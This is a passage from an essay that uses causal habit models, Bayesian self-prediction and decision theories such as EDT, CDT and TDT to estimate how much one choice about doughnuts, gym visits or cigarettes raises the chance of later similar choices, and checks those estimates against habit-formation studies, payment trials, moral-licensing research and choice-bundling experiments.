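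Habit strength in such models differs from the probability of a choice. The doctors dismissed 91% of the alerts, but their average habit strength was 0.40 with α at 0.01 and 0.79 with α at 0.1. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) treats habit as a head start in a race between options, which the person's goals then drive. In that model, the same increase in habit strength could change her choice when the options are nearly level, but make almost no difference when she has a strong reason to choose one of them. So even if α were known for habit strength, w could be larger or smaller. The models share the assumption that repetition strengthens a habit whether or not it brings a reward. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports support for this assumption from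 computational modeling and traces it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of exercise".

When α is 1, the latest choice overwrites everything before it, as *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task* notes of its own version of the rule. A person with this α who refuses once will always refuse, so the strong reading is true of her. At lower values of α, p keeps drifting until it is close to 0 or 1, where further choices hardly move it. Everyone in the model therefore ends up almost always refusing or almost always accepting, and the probability of ending up a refuser is the current value of p. With α at 0.1 and an even start, that probability is 55% after one refusal and 45% after one acceptance. A single choice can thus make a ten-point difference to a person's chance of ending up a refuser, even though it has no visible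 effect on most people who make it.

The total weight of her later choices depends heavily on the model's assumption that a choice's effect on p does not wear off. Suppose that p also slips 5% of the way back to some resting level between one day's choice and the next. With α at 0.1, w is 0.095 for tomorrow, about 0.09 for the day after, and less than 0.01 by the fiftieth day. The weights of all her later choices never add up to more than 1.9, however long she lives. Without the slippage, 249 later choices at 0.1 each add up to 24.9.

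### If each choice reveals a tendency

A choice can also have a carry-over weight without changing anything. Suppose that a dieter refuses dessert at some fixed rate that she doesn't know. One standard way to represent her uncertainty is a Beta distribution, which treats whatever she knows about herself as if it were a record of m past choices, r of them refusals. She predicts that she will refuse next time with probability r/m. If she then refuses, her prediction for later occasions becomes (r + 1)/(m + 1), and if she accepts it becomes r/(m + 1). The difference is

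w = 1/(m + 1)

If she has refused six times in nine choices, her estimated chance of refusing starts at 67%. It rises to 70% after another refusal or falls to 60% after an acceptance, so w, the difference between the two, is 0.1. With a record of 99 choices, w is 0.01. Because her rate is fixed, these predictions apply equally to every later occasion.

The number m can also represent what she knows about people in general, so the record need not consist of real choices. If she thinks every rate of refusing from 0% to 100% is equally likely, m is 2 and w is a third. The pianist's 64 points in Bratman's problem correspond to a record of just over half a choice. As m gets close to 0, the dieter becomes almost sure that she either always refuses or never does, without knowing which. She would then learn nearly everything from a single choice, and w is close to 1. A person who finds the strong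 reading obvious may be thinking of herself in this all-or-nothing way.

Experience reduces this kind of weight. After four years of passing the doughnuts on 250 mornings a year, she has 1,000 past choices as evidence, and w is about 0.001. If she thinks she has changed, she might reasonably count the older choices less, which would keep m lower.

### The same number with two meanings

The two models give identical predictions after one choice if α equals 1/(m + 1), and models like these can also agree over many choices. For example, an urn holds six white balls and three black ones, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same color, which changes the odds of the next draw. The chance of drawing two whites in a row is 6/9 × 7/10, or about 47%. If the dieter has a fixed but unknown rate of refusal and a record of six refusals in nine, the chance that she refuses twice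 in a row is also about 47%, and the two cases agree on every longer sequence too. A list of her choices alone therefore couldn't show whether each refusal had made the next more likely or all of them had come from a fixed rate.

Suppose the dieter is unsure of her starting probability of refusing, with m at 9, and each choice also moves her probability, with α at 0.1. Refusing is evidence that she started higher, and it also raises her probability from there. The combined weight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19. The factor of 0.9 appears because the causal step moves her a tenth of the way from her starting point, which leaves nine tenths of any difference in where she started. If she follows EDT, she uses the full 0.19 when she decides, whereas if she follows CDT, she uses only the 0.1 that her choice causes.

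A follower of TDT would also use 0.1 if the rest of the difference came from appetite or temperament. If part of the difference came from a chance that tomorrow's choice will be another run of today's reasoning, she would add that part to the 0.1.

A critic of EDT would say that the dieter who uses 0.19 refuses dessert partly to get good news about herself. In 1981, the philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong case to show it. He relied on Newcomb's problem, where other theories, including FDT, also recommend taking one box. The dieter's case separates EDT from FDT better, because a follower of FDT would ignore the news about her temperament.

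### The Ten Percent Shift

alkjash's proposal for weakening TDT began as a trick for building habits. alkjash (2018), in *Magic Brain Juice*, had introduced it a month before *TDT for Humans*, using the title phrase for whatever strengthens a pathway in the brain when a person acts. The trick is to assume that every time she makes a choice, it gets 10% easier. If getting to the gym takes 100 units of willpower on the first day, it takes 90 on the second and 80 on the third. By alkjash's count, she spends 500 units in the first ten days and nothing after that. So when she decides whether to go today, she should imagine paying five times today's effort for the results of a whole year.

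The sum is slightly off, since the numbers from 100 down to 10 in steps of 10 add up to 550. More importantly, subtracting ten units a day is different from making each visit 10% easier than the last. If each visit takes 90% of the effort of the one before, the daily efforts are 100, 90, 81, 72.9 and so on. The total is about 651 after ten days and approaches 1,000 in the long run, and every visit still takes some effort.

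alkjash says that the exact numbers don't matter and that effort would realistically level off above zero. But a floor changes the bargain a good deal. If the effort falls toward 20 units instead of 0, a year of daily visits costs about 8,100 units, or 81 times the first day's effort.

*TDT for Humans* turned the assumption about effort into its rule that one decision counts for a tenth of making it forever. In Mowshowitz's case, one decision would be worth 10 pounds and ten in a row would be worth the full 100. The causal model above gives the value for a single decision if α is 0.1. A single choice then raises the probability of every later one by a tenth, so the person choosing should credit it with a tenth of what they are all worth. (Today's payoff counts in full, which makes the credit slightly larger.) This requires reading "10% easier" as "ten percentage points more likely", which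 is a different claim, because a choice can become much easier for someone who was going to make it anyway without becoming much more likely.

The second half doesn't follow from the model. After ten refusals in a row, her probability of refusing is 65 points higher than it would have been after ten acceptances, because the combined effect is 1 − 0.9¹⁰. She would need 29 in a row for the difference to reach 95 points. A reader of *TDT for Humans* who took a very long time to find new habits natural estimated their own figure as closer to 1%. At that rate, ten choices in a row make a difference of less than ten points, and it takes 299 to reach 95.

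Readers of the earlier post had other doubts about the arithmetic. One had made detailed diet and exercise plans, but they tended to collapse around the tenth session, just when they should have stopped taking effort. alkjash replied that the trick was mostly for getting started. Another reader had easily given up a yoga routine after seven years or more. A third, Raemon, was wary of putting any number in the name, and pointed out that not going to the gym is also a habit.

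The causal model already includes Raemon's point, because accepting lowers p by the same rule by which refusing raises it. For someone who usually refuses, a lapse changes p more than another refusal does. At 90%, with α at 0.1, another refusal takes her to 91% and a lapse takes her to 81%. The weight is still 0.1, which is the ten-point gap between those results, but nine of the ten points come from the lapse.

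### What one doughnut weighs

The office doughnuts, at about 0.05 pounds each and 13 pounds a year, show how much depends on w. On the first of the year's 250 working days there are 249 later choices, so she should count today's doughnut as 1 + 249w doughnuts:

| Carry-over weight | Doughnuts to count today | Pounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 250 | 13 |

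Even a very small weight matters when there are so many later choices. At a weight of 0.004, the later choices together count as much as today's doughnut. At 0.01 they count two and a half times as much, though the total is still only about a seventieth of what the strong reading implies. These figures assume that the weight doesn't fade. If α is 0.1 and the effect fades by 5% a day, as in the earlier example, today's doughnut counts as 2.9 doughnuts, or 0.15 pounds.

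The last column relies on a crude rule that 3,500 calories equal a pound. The mathematics magazine *Plus* points out that the rule predicts a steady loss for as long as someone keeps cutting calories, so a dieter would eventually weigh nothing. It also fails for weight gain, because a heavier body uses more energy. Mother Jones' *Calorie Counting in the Gamma Quadrant* (2010) gives the example of a sedentary 200-pound man who adds a 210-calorie cookie to his daily diet. The rule predicts that he will gain about 22 pounds every year without end, but an American Cancer Society calculator predicts that his weight will settle at about 215 pounds.

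At the same ratio, the doughnuts would eventually add about nine pounds, no matter how many years she ate them. The calorie rule doesn't affect how many doughnuts to count. But if the harm levels off, we can't just add the payoffs, and an extra doughnut matters less to someone who already eats one every day.

### Counting the same year 250 times

Someone who accepts the strong reading counts the whole year's 13 pounds against today's doughnut. If she does this on all 250 working days, the total is 250 years' worth of weight, or about 3,200 pounds, though she can gain only 13 that year. Even if she counts against each doughnut only the weight gained from it and the later ones, the total is more than 125 years' worth. This looks like double counting. The weak reading doesn't avoid this, because with w at 0.1 the second method still gives about 13 years' worth.

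Totals like these do not prove that the amount attributed to any single choice is wrong. If a safe opens only when two people both turn their keys, each can correctly think that getting the contents depends on their own key, given that the other person will turn theirs. Crediting each person with the full contents gives a total of twice what is in the safe. A carry-over weight likewise measures the difference one choice makes, and such differences can add up to more than the whole.

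A person makes the error when she counts the benefits of all her later refusals but the lost pleasure of only one. Suppose that each doughnut gives her pleasure worth 3 and does harm worth 2, with no discounting. A year of 250 doughnuts then gives pleasure worth 750 and does harm worth 500, so she should eat them. But if she compares the pleasure of today's doughnut with the harm of all 250, she will refuse, and if she reasons this way every morning, she will end the year 250 worse off. The formula avoids this error because every u is a net payoff, with the lost pleasure already subtracted.

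Mowshowitz's question outside the pizza shop can lead to this mistake, because it compared one day's garlic knots with the full effect of never having eaten any. He may well have been right that the knots weren't worth it, but someone asking the same question could also turn down a treat that was worth it. alkjash's advice to act as if the long-term rewards of a choice arrived at once has the same flaw, unless the reader also counts the long-term costs.

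A follower of TDT can answer the charge of double counting by saying that there is only one decision to credit. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) quotes the instruction in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that an agent treat her choice as determining the result of a computation, "and hence all instantiations of that computation". Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of psychological twins in separate rooms, who receive $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. A twin who follows FDT considers how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude. If she cares about both twins, she credits cooperation with $2,000,000. Her twin does the same, but adding the two figures counts one conclusion twice.

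The dieter can give this reply only for mornings on which she runs the same reasoning on the same input, apart from differences that her reasoning ignores. A little noise makes little difference. Take the smoker who does the opposite of what she concluded 1% of the time. If she concludes that she should refuse, she has a 99% chance of refusing each cigarette, and if she concludes the opposite, she has a 1% chance, so the weight of the conclusion is 0.98. But if on the fortieth morning the dieter takes into account that she has refused 39 times, or that it is her birthday, she has a second decision to make, and the first could at most have made one answer to it more likely.

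Most people's years probably contain both kinds of morning. Suppose that 60 of the 250 mornings are so alike that she reasons identically on all of them, and that her conclusion has a weight of 0.01 for each of the other 190. She should then credit that conclusion with about 62 doughnuts. On the next of the 60 mornings, she will repeat the calculation and get the same figure, but she will be counting the same 62 doughnuts again.

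## Evidence on whether one choice makes the next more likely

So far every value of w has been an assumption. A dieter who wants to know whether today's doughnut counts as 3.5 doughnuts or 26 needs a measured value. Psychologists and economists have measured how automatic an act becomes with repetition, and how long people continue it after someone stops paying them for it, but they have seldom measured w itself.

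### Repeating an act every day

In *How are habits formed*, Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010) asked 96 volunteers, nearly all postgraduate students, to choose a healthy act they did not already do and to do it once a day for 84 days, always after the same daily event. Typical choices were eating a piece of fruit with lunch and running for 15 minutes before dinner. The volunteers regularly rated statements such as "I do without thinking", and the researchers added seven of these ratings into an automaticity score from 0 to 42. The median score at the start was 3.

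For many people the score rose quickly at first and then leveled off. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's scores:

y = a − be^(−cx)

Here y is the score on day x, a is the plateau, b is the distance from the starting score to the plateau, and c is the speed at which that distance shrinks. The curve fitted well for 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data. Among those 39, the median time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days, and the range was 18 to 254 days. The study lasted 84 days, so any longer times are extrapolations.

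In the previous section's causal model, each repetition closes a fraction α of the remaining gap, which produces the same curve for a person who never misses a day. The median c was 0.042, which corresponds to an α of about 0.04. The slowest of the 39 had an α of about 0.01 and the fastest about 0.16, so the values Wang and colleagues assumed for their doctors were reasonable.

The model is less accurate for missed days. If α is 0.04, it predicts that someone with a score of 20 will lose 0.8 points when she skips a day. Lally and colleagues found 140 occasions on which a person missed a day after three days in a row, and the score fell by only 0.29 points on average. For 67 of these occasions, they also had a score from after the person resumed, which averaged 0.55 points higher than before the missed day. Over the same period without a missed day, scores rose by 0.79 points, so a single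 omission set people back by about a quarter of a point out of 42. Missing a whole week may do more harm. The same paper cites a twelve-week exercise study in which a missed week predicted worse attendance later, though an illness or a new job could explain both.

An automaticity score, like the doctors' habit strength, is not a probability, since a person may feel that eating fruit at lunch has become automatic and still skip it because the bowl is empty. People also don't report their own habits with complete accuracy. Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, cite a review of 44 studies that found a correlation of only 0.38 between people's reported use of digital media and electronic logs of that use.

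Coaching programs and phone apps use the figure of 66 days, but it is uncertain. In *The Shape of Habits*, de Wit, Bieleke and colleagues point out that with 39 people, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the 13th-ranked time to the 27th. They designed a near-exact repeat of the study with 800 people in Amsterdam, Cambridge, Konstanz and Helsinki.

Other studies also found that habits take months to form and that the time varies widely between people. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed 20 experimental studies with 2,601 participants, four of which reported how long a habit took to form. One, on healthy eating, found a median of 59 days, but only 23% of its participants reached the threshold for a habit. Another, on daily stretching, found a mean of 106 days for people who stretched in the morning and 154 for those who stretched in the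 evening. Individual times in the four studies ranged from 4 to 335 days.

The review also pooled 12 studies that measured habit scores before and after a program. Scores rose by 0.69 standard deviations, which is a large change. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the program's effect from that of anything else that happened in between, and people who volunteer to improve themselves may well have improved anyway. An earlier review of exercise programs, which compared participants with control groups, found a difference of 0.31. Singh and colleagues suggest that their figure may be higher because they included simpler behaviors and programs that aimed explicitly at habits. They also rated 11 of their 20 studies as at high risk of bias.

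Flossing showed the largest gain, at 1.11 standard deviations, and programs to reduce sitting showed no significant gain. This fits the guess by Mowshowitz's reader that flossing suits the method unusually well.

Nearly all of this research concerns starting a behavior, so it is less useful to dieters and smokers than to people who want to floss. Singh and colleagues excluded studies of people trying to give up a bad habit such as smoking. *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life* based its predictions about how habits fade on studies of how they form, because research on fading was lacking. Eating an apple after lunch can become automatic because lunch can trigger a specific act, but it is less clear what becomes automatic when someone turns down cake.

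### Gym visits and handwashing

Electronic records avoid the trouble with questionnaires. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023) uses more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and more than 40 million of handwashing in hospitals. For each person, a machine-learning method identified the circumstances, such as the day of the week, that best predicted whether she would act. The researchers treated a habit as formed once her behavior was about as predictable as it would get. According to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, this took about six months on average for the gym and a few weeks for handwashing.

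Predictability differs from frequency. A member who goes every Monday and no other day is highly predictable, though she goes only once a week. So these times show how long people take to settle into a pattern, which need not involve going often.

Another result is more relevant to w. For 76% of gymgoers, the time since the last visit was an important predictor of the next one, and the longer they had been away, the less likely they were to go. This pattern would be expected if each visit made the next more likely, but also if visits had no effect on each other.

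Imagine a woman who has equal numbers of busy and free weeks. In a busy week she has a 20% chance of going to the gym on any given day, and in a free week a 60% chance, whatever she did the day before. If she goes on Monday, it is probably a free week, and her chance of going on Tuesday is 50%. If she stays home on Monday, her chance for Tuesday is 33%. Someone who looked only at her attendance would calculate a w of 0.17, although going on Monday has no effect on whether she goes on Tuesday.

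Lasting differences between people have the same effect, as with Bratman's pianist. Gym members who live next door or enjoy lifting weights will have gone recently and will go again soon. *A pragmatic behavior-based habit index for adherence to nebulized treatments*, a study of adults with cystic fibrosis, says that past behavior predicts future behavior but does not explain why anyone acted in the first place.

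To find out what a visit itself causes, an experimenter has to change what people do today without changing their temperaments or schedules. Experimenters could in principle do this in a laboratory, but *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) reports that habits are "extremely hard to elicit in the lab". The best substitute so far is to pay people to change what they do.

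### Paying people to exercise

If researchers pay a randomly chosen group to go to the gym and later stop paying them, the paid and unpaid groups should have the same mix of temperaments and busy weeks. Any difference that remains after the payments end must come from the payments or from the visits they led to.

*Incentives to Exercise* (Charness and Gneezy, 2009) reports an early trial of this kind with university students. One group could earn $100 by going to the gym eight times in four weeks. After the payments stopped, that group went a little over once a week, roughly twice as often as before the payments began, while the control group's attendance had hardly changed. The whole gain came from students who had not been regular gymgoers.

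An extra 0.6 visits a week means the chance of going on any given day rose by almost nine percentage points. If the money produced about six visits that the students would not otherwise have made, and each contributed equally to that rise, one visit raised the chance of going on each later day by about 1.4 points, which gives a w of roughly 0.014.

Later trials found smaller effects. *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (Acland and Levy, 2015) used a similar payment and found an increase afterward of about a quarter of a visit a week, much of which had disappeared by the time students returned from winter break. On the same assumptions, w was about 0.006 before the increase faded. *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2018) tested rewards worth $30 or $60 for new gym members who came nine times in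 their first six weeks. The offers had only small effects on the 690 participants' attendance during those weeks and none afterward. Because the rewards produced few extra visits, the trial provides little evidence about whether extra visits make later ones more likely.

The largest experiment has the same limitation. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 54 four-week programs on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programs significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, but only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. For someone who would otherwise have gone six times in those weeks, even a 27% increase is fewer than two extra visits. With a w of 0.014, two extra visits would add about a fifth of a visit a week afterward, which is hard to detect because attendance varies so much. The result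 is strong evidence against a w of 0.1, which would have added well over one visit a week for as long as the effect lasted.

Four weeks may also be too short for a habit to form. Economists often assume a month is enough, but Buyalskaya and colleagues estimate from their own records that a gym habit takes about six months. If early visits do little until enough have accumulated, these trials would have missed most of the effect. But Lally and colleagues found that early repetitions strengthen a habit the most.

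Even the gains that did last may not be habits in the psychologist's sense. A student who is paid to go to the gym learns where the machines are and whether she minds exercising around other people. Under CDT, she should count this learning as an effect of going, but she will learn little of this kind on her hundredth visit. This may be why regular gymgoers in the first trial showed no gains.

Trials that paid people to stop smoking are closer to Holton's case. *Incentives for Smoking Cessation* (Notley et al., 2019) pooled more than 30 trials and found that people offered rewards were about one and a half times as likely as others to have quit six months or more after the start. The advantage was only slightly smaller in trials where the rewards had ended by then. So a period of refusing cigarettes probably makes later refusals more likely, at least for some smokers. This is hard to turn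 into a weight for one cigarette, because a person who quits for several weeks has refused hundreds, and part of the benefit comes from getting through nicotine withdrawal.

### Good acts that make worse ones more likely

Sometimes w might be negative. Psychologists call it "moral licensing" when a person who has done something good feels free to do something worse. In one experiment, people who had written about themselves using words for good qualities then gave less to charity than people who had used words for bad ones. A dieter who rewards herself with dessert for going to the gym seems to be doing something similar.

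*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. For a choice that about half of people would otherwise make, that is a drop of about 12 percentage points, or a w of −0.12. If that figure were right, licensing would be several times stronger than any effect in the gym trials.

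That estimate is probably too large, because journals more readily publish studies that find an effect. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, applied two corrections. Small studies tend to report larger effects, and the first correction extrapolates from that trend to what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave an effect of −0.05, which is slightly in the direction of consistency rather than licensing but indistinguishable from zero. The second correction estimates how many unimpressive results went unpublished, and gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspected that the first figure was too low and the second too high. In terms of w, the two figures are about 0.02 and −0.07.

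In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), Blanken and colleagues repeated the charity experiment and a related one. They tested groups of 105 and 150 students and then 940 people online, and found no licensing in any of them. They concluded that writing about one's good qualities is unlikely to produce the effect, which leaves open whether actually doing something good might.

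Other researchers have asked when one good act leads to another. Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012), in *Paying to Be Nice*, proposed that people who give something up to help others come to see themselves as the kind of person who does that and act accordingly the next time, whereas a good deed that requires no sacrifice teaches them little about themselves. Their laboratory and field experiments supported this. Conway and Peetz (2012), in *When Does Feeling Moral Actually Make You a Better Person?*, found that people tended to act consistently with their past good deeds after thinking about them abstractly, and to compensate for them after thinking about the concrete details.

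If both findings hold up, they favor Mowshowitz, because walking past the garlic knots was a sacrifice and he thought of it as one instance of a general rule. But the findings come from individual papers from the same period as the licensing experiments that later failed to replicate, so they deserve similar caution. In most licensing studies, the second act is also of a different kind from the first, so these studies are better evidence about whether a gym visit leads to dessert than about whether it leads to another gym visit.

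### Whether a lapse counts for more than a success

A single w does not separate the effect of a lapse from the effect of a success. Ainslie's evidence that lapses count for more comes from an experiment in *The fragility of cooperation* (Monterosso, Ainslie and colleagues, 2002). In it, 45 pairs of people played the prisoner's dilemma for money, for a median of 1,807 rounds. Once a pair was steadily cooperating or steadily defecting, the researchers falsely told each player that the other had begun to do the opposite, and then, again falsely, that the other had switched back.

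Steady cooperation was more common than steady defection but much easier to disrupt. The effect of a single false report of defection was still visible after the players had received seven later false reports of cooperation. In pairs that had been defecting, one false report of defection undid the effect of four false reports of cooperation.

The causal model with a fixed α cannot produce this asymmetry. In that model, one lapse by a person who nearly always refuses changes her probability of refusing exactly as much as one refusal changes that of a person who nearly always accepts. If self-control works as these games did, one lapse sets back a person who is doing well more than one refusal helps a person who is doing badly.

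A dieter may not respond to a lapse this way. A player who keeps cooperating with a defector loses money on every round, so she has good reason to react quickly to a single defection and to be slow to trust again. The dieter is in a similar position only if refusing today is a waste unless she also refuses tomorrow. In the one study that has tracked individual lapses in a daily habit, by Lally and colleagues, missing a day had very little effect. But those volunteers had undertaken to eat fruit or drink water, and most were probably not fighting a craving, so a missed day gave them little reason to doubt their willpower.

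In Ainslie's unpublished interviews, people trying to break a bad habit were almost evenly divided over whether giving in today makes it harder to resist tomorrow. He thinks those who denied it were probably mistaken, since even an outsider with no theory would expect a lapse to do some harm. But he doesn't say how many people he interviewed or give the exact proportions, and his own theory predicts that a lapse matters. The answers are just as compatible with w being near zero for many people and substantial for others.

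Acland and Levy's trial offers some support for Ainslie's view that people overlook such effects. The students did not seem to foresee that being paid to go to the gym would lead them to go more often afterward. Even so, they greatly overestimated how often they would go.

### What size of w to expect

For a simple act that follows the same cue every day, such as flossing after dinner, w is probably positive. The speeds of habit formation in the study by Lally and colleagues suggest a value of a few hundredths, if a gain in automaticity raises the chance of acting by a similar proportion. w should be largest in the first weeks and shrink as the habit approaches its plateau, when the person has little need of the effect.

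The payment trials put w between zero and about 0.015 for exercise that takes effort and planning. The effect may fade within months, and it seems to depend on people who were not already going to the gym. The Ten Percent Shift assumes a w of 0.1, which is at least six times too high for the gym. The commenter's estimate of closer to 1% was about right.

When the second act is a different kind of good deed from the first, it is unclear whether the first raises or lowers the chance of the second. The effect could be slightly negative or zero. Exercising in the morning, for example, may not make a dieter more likely to refuse dessert in the evening.

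The strong reading was mainly about refusing a temptation, and the evidence is thinnest there. The smoking trials make it likely that w is positive, but they do not measure its size for a single cigarette. If Ainslie is right about lapses, w could be well above the gym figures for a person with a long run of refusals. For someone who has already given in many times, one more refusal may change almost nothing.

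All these values are estimates of what one choice causes, so a follower of EDT would add to them whatever the choice reveals about her. No experiment yielded a w near the value of 1 that the strong reading requires.

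## What the weak reading keeps for self-control

In the gym trials, one visit made each later visit only a percentage point or so more likely. Even with an effect this small, a dieter's later choices about doughnuts can give her a reason to refuse today's. How strong that reason is depends on how she discounts delayed rewards.

### Why adding later choices helps

In symbols, the hyperbolic formula gives a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D a present value of

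V = A/(1 + kD)

where k is again the measure of impatience. Suppose that a woman's k is 1 per day, and that she can have either 4 now or 10 in two days. (The units could be dollars or anything else she likes.) The 4 involves no delay, so it is worth 4 to her. The 10 is worth 10/3, or 3.33, so she takes the 4.

She would have chosen differently in advance. A week before the choice, the small reward is worth 0.5 to her and the large one is worth 1. She keeps preferring the large reward until eight hours before the small one becomes available.

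Now suppose that the same choice comes up again once a week for the next four weeks. These are the values of all five pairs to her today:

| Choice | Small reward | Large reward | Advantage of the large reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4.00 | 3.33 | −0.67 |
| In one week | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| In two weeks | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| In three weeks | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| In four weeks | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

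The large reward is worth 0.67 less than the small one in today's pair but more in every later pair, by a total of 1.24 before rounding. If today's choice settled all five, she would take the large reward. This result depends on hyperbolic discounting. With exponential discounting, a reward loses the same percentage of its value for each day of delay, and Ainslie points out that adding pairs together then leaves their relative values unchanged. Both rewards in each later pair would shrink by the same proportion, so the small reward would be worth more in all five.

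If today's choice only makes the later ones more likely, she should multiply the 1.24 by the carry-over weight, w. She should then wait for the large reward only if w is above about 0.54. At the Ten Percent Shift's weight of 0.1, the later choices add 0.12, which is less than a fifth of what she needs to justify waiting. If she ignores the later choices, the delayed reward has to be above 12 to be worth the wait. That threshold falls to 11.5 when w is 0.1 and to 9 when w is 1. So a 10% shift changes her decision only when the delayed reward is between 11.5 and 12, where the two options were already close.

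A w of 0.1 would be enough if both rewards in every later pair were about 5.4 times as large as today's. (Multiplying all five pairs by the same amount would change nothing.) A longer series would also help, but mainly if the choices came often. She discounts distant rewards so heavily that she would need about 55 years of weekly choices. If the choice came up every day, 14 later choices would be enough. With the w of 0.014 from the first gym trial, even daily choices would have to continue for 47 years.

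The weight w may also be much larger for some people than for others. In Ainslie's theory, a person treats today's choice as a test case, so her choice next week depends on how confident she is that she will keep waiting. Suppose her confidence is just high enough to make waiting seem worthwhile. If she takes the 4 today, her confidence drops below that level, so she takes the 4 next week as well, which lowers her confidence further. Her w is close to 1, while someone whose confidence is far above or below that level has a w near 0. A trial that measures only averages could easily miss this difference. If one person in fifty had a w of 0.5 and everyone else had a w of 0, the average would be 0.01.

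### The exception that always looks best

So far the woman has compared taking the small reward every time with taking the large one every time. But there is a third plan, and she likes it better than either:

| Plan | Present value |
|---|---|
| Small reward every time | 5.09 |
| Large reward every time | 5.66 |
| Small reward today, large reward every later time | 6.33 |

She does best by making an exception today, however long the series is, because today's pair is the only one in which she prefers the small reward. But next week she will be in the same position and will want to make an exception then too. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, describes a smoker who would most like to smoke today and quit tomorrow, but cannot carry out this plan because she will have the same preferences tomorrow. The woman has a reason to wait only if she believes that taking the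 4 today puts some of the later 10s at risk.

Experimenters can rule out the exception by "bundling", which makes a single choice binding for a whole series. In 2001 Kirby and Guastello tested this with students who chose between a smaller amount of money immediately and a larger amount a week later, once a week for five weeks. Ainslie reports that students who had to choose for all five weeks at once picked the larger amount substantially more often than students who chose week by week, and that the effect was even greater when the reward was pizza. In 2003 Ainslie and Monterosso found a similar effect in rats, which chose the larger, later reward more often when one choice fixed the outcome of three trials. Rats presumably have no views about principles or self-image, so this suggests that part of the effect comes just from the way delayed rewards add up.

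*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found four bundling experiments, three with positive results. In two of the four, by Kirby and Guastello and by Hofmeyr and colleagues, the experimenters left some participants free to choose each time but suggested at the start that their first choice would usually predict the later ones. According to the review, these participants discounted delayed rewards less than those who heard no such suggestion, and participants whose first choice was binding discounted them less still. The suggestion is close to the weak reading, while a binding choice forces the strong reading to be true. The arithmetic predicts that both would help and that the binding choice would help more.

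These experiments had a flaw. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and five payments add up to more than one, so the participants might have been responding to the size of the total. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, removed this problem by splitting fixed totals into installments. They asked 252 people online to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later, with each sum arriving either all at once or in three or nine equal payments. One choice, for example, was between three payments of about $167, starting today, and three of about $333, starting in three weeks. Stein and Madden adjusted the delay until each participant was roughly indifferent between the two options. People were willing to wait longer when the money came in a series, and longest when there were nine payments. The average effect was about the size that the hyperbolic formula predicts,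 but the data were too imprecise to show a close match. The money was hypothetical, and most people finished the survey in about six minutes.

Smokers weigh a pleasure now against harm later, so experiments with delayed losses are more relevant to them. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that bundling had a larger effect on how cigarette smokers valued delayed losses than on how they valued delayed gains. But outside the laboratory, nobody binds a smoker to make the same choice every day, so she can always plan to smoke this cigarette and refuse the rest.

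Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, left that plan available to participants. They offered 80 undergraduates a free rental of either a highbrow or a lowbrow film. Other students had rated the highbrow films as virtuous and the lowbrow films as more of a vice. Khan and Dhar told one group that there would be another free rental the following week. Thinking of the choice as part of a series made this group more indulgent, and 80% of them picked a lowbrow film for the coming weekend, compared with 57.5% of the students who expected only one rental.

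Khan and Dhar attribute this to optimism. Students who expected a second choice could tell themselves they would pick something worthier next time, so they felt less guilty about picking the fun film now. In a separate experiment, people predicted that they would make more virtuous choices than they later did. This resembles moral licensing, except that the good deed that excuses the indulgence has not happened yet. The result also fits the bundling experiments better than it first seems to. As Khan and Dhar point out, adding up the harm from a series of indulgences restrains people only if they think their present choice predicts the later ones. If they expect to choose well later whatever they do now, indulging just this once is the best plan, and reminding them of the series only draws attention to that option.

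It is less clear that the same thing would happen to a dieter. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) found that most consumers see a failure of self-control when they go against a long-term goal in a way they expect to regret, but not when they simply choose a pleasurable food over a useful one. Probably few of the students had set out to watch more serious films. Someone who has resolved to lose weight is harmed more by an exception, so she has more reason to doubt that it will be the last. Still, telling her to "think of all the other desserts" isn't enough, because she also has to believe that tonight's choice affects them.

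### Firm rules

A person who believes the strong reading does not consider making an exception today. To her, today's choice is also every later choice, so she thinks she cannot take the small reward today and the large ones afterward. She compares 5.66 for always waiting with 5.09 for always taking the small reward, and waits.

The advice to decide by principle rather than case by case is much older than discount curves. Ainslie traces it from Aristotle through Kant to the Victorian psychologist James Sully, who thought that will consisted of uniting particular actions "under a common rule". A firm rule also saves effort. Dar and colleagues studied two groups of smokers who regularly abstain: Orthodox Jews on the Sabbath and flight attendants during flights. Neither group felt any urge to smoke at those times, although both had strong urges the rest of the time. They seem not to crave a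 cigarette when smoking is not allowed. But these rules get much of their force from religion or an employer, and a dieter who makes a private rule has the backing of neither.

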